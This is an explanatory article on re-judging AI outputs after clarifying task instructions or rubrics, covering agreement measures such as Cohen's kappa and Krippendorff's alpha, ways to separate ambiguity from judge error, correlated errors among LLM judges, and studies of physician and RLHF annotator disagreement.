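# Re-judging AI outputs after clarifying the task instructions or rubric

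## How a re-judging study works

Re-judging is a method for finding out why judges of AI outputs disagree. A judge is a person or an AI model that scores outputs, compares them, or marks them as pass or fail. Researchers call a large language model (LLM) that does this an LLM judge or an autorater. Developers use judges' verdicts to rank their models, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they also train models on people's comparisons of outputs.

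Suppose two judges must pass or fail an AI system's five-sentence summary of a forty-page audit, and their only instruction is to pass it if it is "good". One judge fails it because it omits two of the audit's main findings. The other passes it because a reader can get the gist in twenty seconds. Both read carefully, but the first took "good" to mean complete and the second took it to mean short, and the instruction allows either reading. The person who ordered the summaries then adds that they are for managers who will read only one paragraph, and both judges assess the same summary again. If they now agree, the lack of that information probably caused their disagreement.

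This cause of disagreement is called specification ambiguity. The instructions allow more than one reasonable reading, so careful judges can reach different verdicts. The same two verdicts could also have other causes. The instructions may have said that a good summary covers every main finding, and the judge who passed this one may have skimmed the audit and missed the gap. That is judge error, a verdict that is wrong under the intended reading. Or both judges may know about the busy managers and see that two findings are missing, but disagree about whether the time saved is worth the loss. That is a difference in values, which rereading the audit or the instructions will not resolve.

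One pair of verdicts is not enough to tell these causes apart. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out that when an LLM is checked against human labels, as is common, a mismatch may mean that the LLM is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the rule allow several defensible interpretations. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* adds that many rating tasks force raters to pick one rating even when they find more than one reasonable, so the recorded verdict does not show that other ratings also seemed reasonable.

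The judges first score a set of outputs under the original instructions. The researcher counts the disagreements and often reads the disputed outputs to see what the judges differed over. The researcher then adds a clarification, which is any statement of intent, definition, rule or example that settles how to read the task. The judges score the outputs again, and the researcher compares the two rounds. The disagreement that remains is called residual disagreement.

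### Variants

A clarification can concern the user's intent. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took queries that leave out something a good answer depends on and attached follow-up questions with answers, as if the assistant had asked and the user had replied. One of their sample questions is "How long would you like the summary to be?", and an answer to it would largely settle the audit case.

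A study can also clarify the rubric, the written criteria that a judge applies. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an LLM break rubrics into clauses, one per criterion, and had five LLM judges give a verdict on every clause. For each clause, they computed how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed. An editor model then rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five for each quality being evaluated and never more than half of the clauses.

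A study can also revise the labelling guidelines, or codebook, the longer document that annotators work from. Nakamura and colleagues did this with political texts rather than AI outputs, but the same procedure applies to both. Three people and 13 LLMs decided whether each of 100 passages of advice to American leaders in Cold War crises dealt with the adversary's domestic politics. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and the people and LLMs coded the same passages again. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But these three were the paper's authors and had written the new codebook, so they understood it better than any hired annotator would.

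Judges who take part in both rounds remember their earlier verdicts, get better with practice, and can guess from a clarification which of those verdicts the researcher disliked. But a strict judge stays in both rounds, so differences in strictness between people can't be mistaken for an effect of the wording. Using new judges for the second round avoids the memory problem, but they may differ from the first group in strictness, and a study needs more of them. Malaviya and colleagues used separate human judges for each setting. Each judge saw one query, either with or without the added context, and three people judged every example, for 2,700 ratings in all. The judges who saw the context also had to check each response against every stated detail before giving an overall preference, so they had a somewhat different task as well as more information.

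An LLM can judge the same output twice in separate calls without carrying anything over, but its scores still vary somewhat from run to run. When Han and Kim repeatedly ran the same judges on the same news summaries and rubric, GPT-6 Luna gave a different score in about 25% of the pairs of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with its randomness setting at zero, did so in about 2%. A researcher who doesn't measure this variation will attribute to the clarification some verdict changes that would have happened anyway.

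In some studies, only one group of judges rates the material again after the wording changes. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) reworded a checklist for the reporting quality of research papers by replacing vague terms with observable criteria, separating questions that asked two things at once, and removing "if–then" follow-ups. Only the LLMs then re-judged the original set of 38 papers, so the later comparison is between human answers to the old questions and LLM answers to the new ones. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by showing the edited rubric to both human and LLM judges.

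A re-judging study can keep the same outputs or generate new ones. Keeping them makes it easier to isolate the effect of the clarification, because new outputs may be easier to judge. In one setting, Malaviya and colleagues gave the context only to the judges, who rated responses the models had written without it. In another, the models saw the context before writing new responses, so any change in agreement may come from the responses as much as from the judges. Keeping the outputs also carries a risk, because a researcher who writes a clarification after studying 30 disputed outputs may produce a rule that fits those 30 and few others. Han and Kim addressed this by identifying the contested clauses on 20% of their material and comparing the old and new rubrics on the remaining 80%, where the judges scored every output under both.

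Older work on summarisation often re-judged only the disputed part. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters scored summaries from 1 to 5, then discussed and re-rated those on which any two of them differed by 2 or more points. *OpinSummEval* (2023) describes a stricter routine in which annotators redo every batch whose agreement falls below a threshold. They may refine the guidelines between rounds but may not tell each other which scores they intend to give. Without that ban, agreement might rise because raters persuaded each other rather than because the guidelines improved. Even with it, a batch picked for its low agreement will tend to show higher agreement the second time (regression to the mean).

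Raters tend to agree more in the second round. In *SummEval* (2020), agreement among the expert raters rose from 0.41 to 0.71, though they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and the paper attributes the gain on relevance to fuller guidelines. Neither comparison separates the effect of the guidelines' wording from the effect of judging a second time.

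### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the plainest measure, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives it as a basic way to check an LLM judge against a human:

percentage agreement = outputs with the same verdict / all outputs

Percent agreement can be high by chance alone. Two judges who toss coins agree on half of the outputs on average, and two who each pass 90% of outputs at random agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

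Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two judges:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If one judge passes a share a of the outputs and the other a share b, the agreement expected by chance is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha turns the same idea round and counts disagreement:

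α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result if all the verdicts were randomly reassigned. With pass/fail verdicts and an overall pass share p, it is 2p(1 − p), apart from a small-sample correction. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that this correction is negligible at ordinary sample sizes. Alpha works for any number of judges, for graded scales, and for data with gaps, which is why it is so common in this literature. Kappa uses each judge's own pass rate, while alpha pools them, so their values can diverge when one judge is much stricter than the other.

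Entropy describes a single output rather than the whole set. If a share p of the judges passes it,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

with H = 0 when the judges are unanimous. With five judges a 4–1 vote gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 vote 0.97; an even division gives the maximum of 1 bit. A researcher can therefore rank outputs by entropy and read the worst ones first. Nakamura and colleagues use a close relative, Gini impurity, which for pass/fail verdicts is 2p(1 − p). Neither corrects for chance.

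### An example with 100 outputs

Suppose two judges pass or fail 100 summaries and disagree on 30. After a clarification, they judge the same summaries again and disagree on 12. The table shows the first round and two versions of the second. In one version, half of all verdicts are still "pass"; in the other, the clarification has also made both judges more lenient, and 90% of verdicts are "pass". In each round, each judge passes half of the disputed summaries, so neither is stricter than the other.

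| | Before | After, 50% pass | After, 90% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 35 | 44 | 84 |
| Both fail | 35 | 44 | 4 |
| Split | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Percentage agreement | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Alpha | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Mean entropy (bits) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Before the clarification, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. If the pass rate stays at 50%, alpha rises to 1 − 0.12/0.50 = 0.76. If the pass rate moves to 90%, alpha falls to 1 − 0.12/0.18 = 0.33, even though the judges split on as many summaries as in the middle column. (The small-sample correction changes these values to 0.403, 0.761 and 0.337.) Without the correction, kappa equals alpha here. If the same judge had passed the summary in all 30 of the original splits, kappa would have been 0.45 and alpha still 0.40. Mean entropy gives the same information as the share of splits, because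 two judges can only agree or divide evenly.

The fall in alpha is partly an artefact of the high pass rate. At a 90% pass rate, each additional split between the judges lowers alpha by about 0.056, compared with 0.02 at 50%, so a handful of verdicts can change it substantially. But the judges also agree less often about which summaries should fail. Before the clarification, when one judge failed a summary, the other failed it too in 35 cases out of 50. Afterwards, in the lenient version, this happens in 4 cases out of 10. The judges are therefore less useful for catching bad summaries than before, even though percentage agreement rose from 70% to 88%.

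Real data contain starker cases. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges assess the same AI responses in six languages. When judging whether responses in areas such as regulated advice were safe, Command-A gave matching verdicts across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. GPT-4o-Mini's verdicts matched every time, and its alpha is undefined because calculating it means dividing by expected disagreement, which is zero when a judge gives only one verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both percent agreement and alpha for this reason, and a re-judging study should add the pass rate in each round. Without the pass rates, a reader cannot use the percentages to distinguish the last two columns of the table, or explain why their alphas differ.

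### Reliability and validity

All four measures concern reliability, which is whether judges give the same verdicts. They don't cover validity, which is whether the verdicts measure what the person who set the task wanted to know. If the clarification in the audit case had said "prefer short summaries" when the managers needed every finding, the two judges might have agreed on all 100 summaries and been wrong about many of them.

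A single judge can also be reliable without being valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.95 or more) but favoured responses because of their position. Each pair of responses appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points.

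To check validity, a study needs a reference judgment from the task's author, an expert or a human panel. Han and Kim therefore separately scored how well the LLM judges agreed with each other and how well they agreed with human raters. A change that improves agreement between judges can reduce validity. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of replacing a judgment about meaning with a keyword count, which anyone can repeat but which may miss the concept. They also warn that a rule such as "mark every unclear case as a fail" may raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

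### The simple inference

The obvious reading of the fall from 30 splits to 12, that 18 splits came from ambiguity and 12 from judge error, depends on substantial assumptions. If it is right, a team should fix the instructions first, then the judges. Under further assumptions, the team can also use a formula to convert the remaining splits into an error rate.

Attributing the drop of 18 splits to ambiguity and the remaining 12 splits to error assumes that the clarification changed only how the judges read the task. If they were also more careful or more practised in the second round, some of the 18 were errors that they stopped making. It also assumes that the clarification resolved every ambiguity. A rule that settles whether a summary should be short or complete, but not whether it may use jargon, will leave some ambiguity among the 12, where it will look like error. Finally, it assumes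 that the new wording created no new confusion. The 18 is a net change, and 22 resolved splits with 4 new ones would give the same total, so the researcher has to follow each output through both rounds instead of comparing totals.

The subtraction also assumes that each split has a single cause, so that the causes add up. This may not hold, because two errors can cancel out. A judge who misreads "good" and also overlooks a missing finding may happen to reach the same verdict as a colleague, and correcting only the misreading would then create a split where there had been none.

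The calculation leaves out differences in values. It assumes that every output has one right verdict once the instructions are clear. If that is false, some of the 12 are disagreements in which neither judge is mistaken. The 18 may include such disagreements too, because a judge who thinks brevity has too many drawbacks for the managers can still follow a rule that favours it, and so reach the same verdict as the other judge without changing their mind.

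Finally, the inference relies on the assumption that judges who agree are both right. When both make the same mistake, they do not disagree, so the mistake is not included in either the 18 or the 12.

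## The view that what remains is judge error

If two judges read a task the same way, and one passes a summary that the other fails, at least one of them has made a mistake. On this view, a good clarification removes the disagreements that the wording caused, and any that remain are mistakes. A team that accepts this can stop editing the instructions and work on the judges instead, by training them, giving them more time or replacing them.

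If every output has one right verdict, and the clarification has told every judge what that verdict depends on, a team can estimate how often its judges are wrong by counting the outputs on which they disagree, without paying an expert for the right answers.

### From splits to an error rate

Suppose that two judges give pass/fail verdicts, that each gets a share e of the outputs wrong, and that one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. They split when the first is wrong and the second is right, which has probability e(1 − e), or when the reverse happens, which has the same probability. So

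split rate = 2e(1 − e)

In the example with 100 summaries, the judges still disagreed on 12 after the clarification. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.12 gives each judge an error rate, e, of about 6.4%. The equation also has a second solution, 93.6%, because two judges who were wrong that often would disagree on the same share of summaries. Ruling it out requires assuming that the judges are right more than half the time.

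The formula also treats the judges as equally accurate. If one judge makes no mistakes and the other makes 12, they split on 12 summaries too. A third judge can help here. If two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂ make unrelated mistakes and agree on a share a of the outputs, then

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three judges form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. Suppose judge A agrees with B and with C on 88% of the summaries, but B and C agree with each other on only 80%. Solving the equations gives an error rate of about 0.9% for A and about 11.3% each for B and C. Researchers have long used agreement this way. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) cites earlier work, including methods for estimating the accuracy of medical tests when no definitive diagnosis is available.

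### Mistakes that both judges make

On a pass/fail item, a mistake that both judges make counts as agreement. A split contains one wrong verdict out of two, and a shared mistake contains two out of two. This gives an equation that holds whether or not the mistakes are related:

average error rate = half the split rate + the share of outputs that both judges get wrong

With 12 splits in 100, the average error rate is therefore at least 6%. Only shared mistakes can raise it above that, and they can't be counted from the splits. The 6.4% figure assumes that shared mistakes occur only as often as they would by chance, in about 0.4 of every 100 summaries.

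Judges can easily share more mistakes than that. If a summary gives a wrong figure in confident prose, it may well fool both of them. Let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. Both judges are then wrong with probability e² + ρe(1 − e), and the formula becomes

split rate = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the same 12 splits imply an error rate of about 13.9%, more than twice the first estimate. The table gives the results for other correlations.

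| Correlation of errors | Implied error rate of each judge | Summaries in 100 that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.4 |
| 0.21 | 8.3% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 7.9 |
| 0.56 | 16.3% | 10.3 |

The values 0.21 and 0.56 come from real LLM judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models and two prompt styles. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91–93% of the time. Those three all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

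These figures can be used to check the simple formula against judges whose accuracy is known. Two judges with an 8% error rate and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors would disagree on about 6.5% of items. The formula, which assumes independent errors, would then give an estimated error rate of about 3.4%, less than half the true rate.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, against 0.40 between three Gemini models. Pairing a frontier judge with a weaker open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. Several judges can also make the same mistake when a clause is easy to misapply. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks,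 two LLM judges both passed a response that broke a negatively worded medical criterion.

To use the correlated formula, a team has to know ρ, and measuring ρ requires trusted answers for a sample of outputs. The team could use those answers to measure the judges' error rates directly, so it would have little reason to use the formula. Without trusted answers, it can establish only a minimum error rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves such a bound for annotators who are more likely to be right when a colleague is right. In a large panel whose members agree on 88% of items on average, mean accuracy can be at most √0.88, or 93.8%, and it may be much lower.

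Checking one judge against imperfect human labels has the same problem. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) considers a classifier that matches the labels 90% of the time when the labels are right 90% of the time. The classifier's true accuracy could be 100% if every mismatch is a bad label, or 80% if the classifier repeats every label error and is also wrong in every mismatch.

### Splits that are not mistakes

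The formula underestimates the error rate when the judges share mistakes, and overestimates it when some splits involve no mistake by either judge. Suppose 3 of the 12 remaining splits concern jargon, which the clarification did not mention, and 2 concern how much completeness the managers should give up for speed. Mistakes then account for only 7 splits. The count of remaining splits is still 12, but the estimated error rate is 3.6% if the judges' mistakes are independent and 7.6% if they have a correlation of 0.5.

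Guidelines often leave some cases undecided. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human annotators marked AI answers to riddles from different cultures. They agreed on the scores but much less on which of 13 error types an answer contained (kappa 0.41). The paper attributes this mostly to the guideline, which did not specify, for example, when to label an answer "hallucinated" and when to label it as the wrong thing from the right category.

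A judge may also fail to apply a rule that is in the guideline. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human annotator on 521 fields of AI-written citations. They disagreed on 102, and two patterns explain 66 of those. In one, the guideline counted related entry types as partial matches, but the LLM marked every mismatch as wrong. In the other, the LLM marked citations wrong when they gave the identifier of a paper's preprint instead of its published version, while the human treated the two as versions of one work.

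The first pattern is judge error by definition, since the verdicts go against the guideline, but it fits the formula poorly. The formula spreads mistakes over all the outputs at a rate e, while this mistake occurs whenever a certain kind of case comes up. A worked example in the instructions might remove it, so a team that replaced the judge could be wasting its money. But telling a judge what to attend to isn't always enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied Jev, a specialised judging model whose maker warns that it may read negation and the scope of a rule too literally. LLM judges explicitly told to heed both still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The results don't establish whether the cause was literal reading, shared training or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

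The most direct way to check whether a split contains a mistake is to have someone else decide it. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed items on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, without seeing which judge had given which verdict. On JudgeBench, where the questions have checkable answers, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 splits and with JEV on one. This fits the error view well, although one judge made nearly all of the mistakes. On RewardBench, a set of paired responses, they sided with GPT-6 on 17 of 29 splits and with JEV on 5, and could not choose on the other 7. The human decisions were also less certain on RewardBench, where the first annotator agreed with a separate LLM rater on 58% of items, compared with 83.5% on JudgeBench.

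### Annotators who re-judge their own labels

An outsider who makes the decision may simply share one judge's reading. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, instead asked annotators whether they still accepted their own reasons. The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and decides whether it makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label.

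At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations, including their own, without names. They decided whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error unless at least one person who gave it re-approved their own explanation.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because the premise covers only how low the price may be, and later stood by this. One chose "true" and another chose "false", but both rejected their own explanations in the second round, so both labels count as errors. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for "false", so a rule based on the majority of an annotator's peers would have kept that label.

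Across the 500 items, the annotators had given 878 distinct labels. They later rejected 129 of their own labels as errors, or about 15%, leaving 749. These errors affected 188 items, and removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Mistakes were therefore common, and they accounted for some of what had looked like differences of interpretation.

But mistakes do not explain most of the disagreement. If each item had only one right label, at least 378 of the original 878 labels would have to be wrong, and the annotators rejected only about a third that many of their own labels. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained. The share of disagreement due to mistakes would probably be different for ordinary items, since Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew theirs from a collection in which earlier annotators had already disagreed. The rule can also misclassify labels. An annotator who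 makes the same mistake twice will approve the wrong label, and one who reads a colleague's persuasive explanation may give up a defensible one.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data under two definitions of error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error that other items had when error meant departing from the group's consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds when it meant a label that the annotator later rejected. People who departed from the consensus on ambiguous items thus tended to stand by their labels. Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which partly accounts for the ninefold figure but would not explain the lower odds under the second definition.

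They also found that some annotators were much more likely than others to reject their own work. An annotator one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the average odds of doing so. An error rate based on self-correction therefore depends a good deal on who does the correcting, and with four annotators, one unusually self-critical person can change it.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

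A much larger dataset comes from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians decide whether AI responses to medical conversations meet written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each case was one response judged on one of 34 criteria, and 94% of cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every disagreement came from a mistake and the mistakes were independent, the formula would give each physician an error rate of about 12.9%.

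Borgohain and Mariathas first split the variance in the verdicts into differences between physicians (2.4%), differences between criteria (15.8%), and a remainder that neither explains (81.8%). The 2.4% covers only how strict or lenient physicians are in general. Random mistakes, where a physician passes some bad responses and fails some good ones, add to the 81.8% instead. Still, the 2.4% is low enough to make it unlikely that a few unusual graders caused the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

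The 81.8% is easy to misread as disagreement because the model has no term for the individual case. When one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, that difference goes into the remainder even if every physician agrees. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a within-case variance of about 0.11, roughly 60% of the total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, more than 20 of the 81.8 percentage points seem to reflect differences between responses that the physicians agreed on.

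A second analysis modeled disagreement itself. Criteria explained only 3.6–6.9% of its variance, depending on the method. Medical specialty, response length and the text of the case predicted disagreement weakly or not at all.

Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. A separate group of physicians had recorded, for 8,526 cases, whether the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, whether it raised a question on which medicine itself is uncertain, or neither. The disagreement rate was 28.0% when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. When the only uncertainty was medical, the rate was almost the same as with none, at 13.4%.

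Borgohain and Mariathas report that these categories explain about 3% of the variance in disagreement and conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if the cases were better written. The 3% figure understates the effect. If the cases with missing or ambiguous information had the same 13.2% disagreement rate as the clear ones, the number of disagreements among the 8,526 would fall by about 31%. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the whole difference, and such conversations may be harder to judge for other reasons. Even so, a team that treated all the remaining disagreement as physician error would probably be blaming physicians for gaps in the material.

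Most of the disagreement has no identified cause. Some may be slips, and some may come from lasting differences in how physicians weigh a particular response. The data can't show how much comes from each, because no physician graded the same case twice. Slips could be a large part, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked again at cases of atypia repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

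### What repeated verdicts add

When the same judge gives different verdicts on the same output under the same instructions, neither a change in wording nor a change of judge can explain the difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls consistency in these repeated verdicts "repeated-trial reliability" and treats it separately from a preference for the first response, sensitivity to prompt wording, and disagreement between judges.

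Repeats make it possible to divide up the splits between two judges. If both had the same chance of passing each summary, they would split with each other exactly as often as each splits with itself on a second run. Any splits beyond that come from stable differences between them:

splits from stable differences = splits between the judges − average splits of a judge with itself

Suppose each judge changes its verdict on 5 of the 100 summaries when it repeats the task. Instability would then account for 5 of the 12 splits that remain after the clarification, and stable differences for the other 7. The 5 unstable splits fit the error view best, although a judge may also change its verdict because a summary is a borderline case. The 7 stable splits could come from a fixed mistake by one judge, a different reading or a different priority, and repeating the task more times will not show which.

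LLM judges can be very unstable. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, was Qwen 3, and it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Han and Kim measured instability before and after clarifying a rubric for news summaries. The share of repeat runs with different scores fell from 25% to 21% for GPT-6 Luna and from 10% to 5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but it rose from 9% to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6% to 9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The average over all five judges fell only from 10.4% to 9.7%, although the judges agreed with each other more. Most of the gain in agreement therefore seems to have come from smaller stable differences between judges, rather than from individual judges becoming more consistent.

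People may remember their first answer, so a repeat judgment should come weeks later. With an LLM, the developer can remove most of the variation by setting its randomness to zero, but this doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but LLaMA-3-8B's scores were further from the human ratings. On mathematics questions, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.03), compared with 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

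## The view that some disagreement should survive clarification

Some tasks have more than one defensible answer, so careful judges can read the instructions the same way, make no mistakes, and still disagree. On this view, a clarification that removes every disagreement on such a task has ruled out defensible answers.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A user can remove the ambiguity by saying which event they mean. A guideline that tells judges to accept only 1957 would also make them agree, but by picking one of two reasonable answers for everybody.

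### The original arguments

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) rejected the common view among AI researchers that agreement between annotators is a sign of good data. They argued that outside mathematics, truth is relative and depends mostly on consensus. Drawing on their experiments with annotated sentences, they proposed "crowd truth", in which many people label the same sentence and researchers keep all the labels as a record of the reasonable interpretations. A follow-up, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), adds that datasets usually hide this range of interpretations, because too few people label each item or because a majority vote discards the minority's labels.

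The spread will also contain mistakes, like the labels that annotators in *VariErr NLI* later rejected as their own errors. But the case for keeping some disagreement requires only that some questions have several good answers, not such a sweeping claim about truth.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement was just noise in natural language inference, the same task as *VariErr NLI*. If people disagreed only because of random slips, one label should stand out as more people rated an item, but very often none did. Disagreements also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski varied how much context the raters saw. Varying the context is closer to a re-judging study than collecting more ratings is, but more context does not clarify how likely a conclusion must be to count as following from the premise. Some of the lasting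 disagreement could therefore come from an unclear task.

Barbara Plank named the phenomenon in her position paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) and argued that it matters when researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. But Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published at seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers still treat disagreement between annotators as technical noise.

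### Why people prefer different AI responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of AI responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said which was better and by how much, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the differences in score. They also restored the items with high disagreement that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out.

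They counted preferences as diverging when annotators favoured different responses, unless all the verdicts were ties or slight preferences. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better than the other.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100. The last column is an inference from the categories, since Zhang and colleagues did not ask the annotators again after clarifying the task.

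| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What a clearer instruction could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request has several readings | 20% | 22% | Remove it, if the user states the intent |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Remove much of it, if the user's needs are known |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Same as for length |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Same as for length |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Remove little without dictating taste |
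| Safety | 16% | 0% | Impose a policy |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Say when the model should attempt an answer |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Impose a policy |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Impose a policy |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% | Say how much an error counts, but not help judges spot it |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database). One response described itself as a robust server, and the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. If the user had added a sentence about what they wanted, it would probably have been clear which was better. Likewise, when someone asks what "Schrodinger's cat" means, judges could agree on the right technical level if they knew how much physics the person had studied.

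Clarification seems less likely to settle a dispute over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". A rubric could require invented words or a regular metre, but both poems might meet those requirements and people would still prefer different ones. More information about the user doesn't settle most disputes about refusals either. When a user asks what a video game about overthrowing the US government should contain, the request is clear enough, but judges disagree about whether the model should help. A rule can make them give the same verdict even though they still disagree.

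Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their categories support the claim about preferences better than the claim about annotator errors. "Errors" in their table means faults in the AI responses, such as invented facts, and there is no category for an annotator who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, so if an annotator chose carelessly between a long response and a short one, the result could easily look like a disagreement about length. Three of the researchers separately classified a fresh sample, and their agreement on the causes was only moderate (an alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2).

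Requiring people to pick one winner can also create disagreement between those who think both responses are fine. Chua and colleagues avoided this by letting 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two judges. A single-winner format would have kept only one of them.

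The 79% is not evidence that participants agreed about which responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two such responses. But each person accepted almost two of the three responses on average, which does suggest that forcing them to choose one would have lost information.

### Labels without a stable preference

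The argument so far has assumed that judges have differing preferences, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether some RLHF labels express a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion (such answers are called "non-attitudes"). People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever a question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different preference.

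PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of AI responses, has examples of both non-attitudes and constructed preferences. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call these ratings non-attitudes, because a greeting offers little to have a preference about. Another annotator rated one neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it an 87 and then a 54. The researchers call these ratings constructed preferences, because the answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator has in mind.

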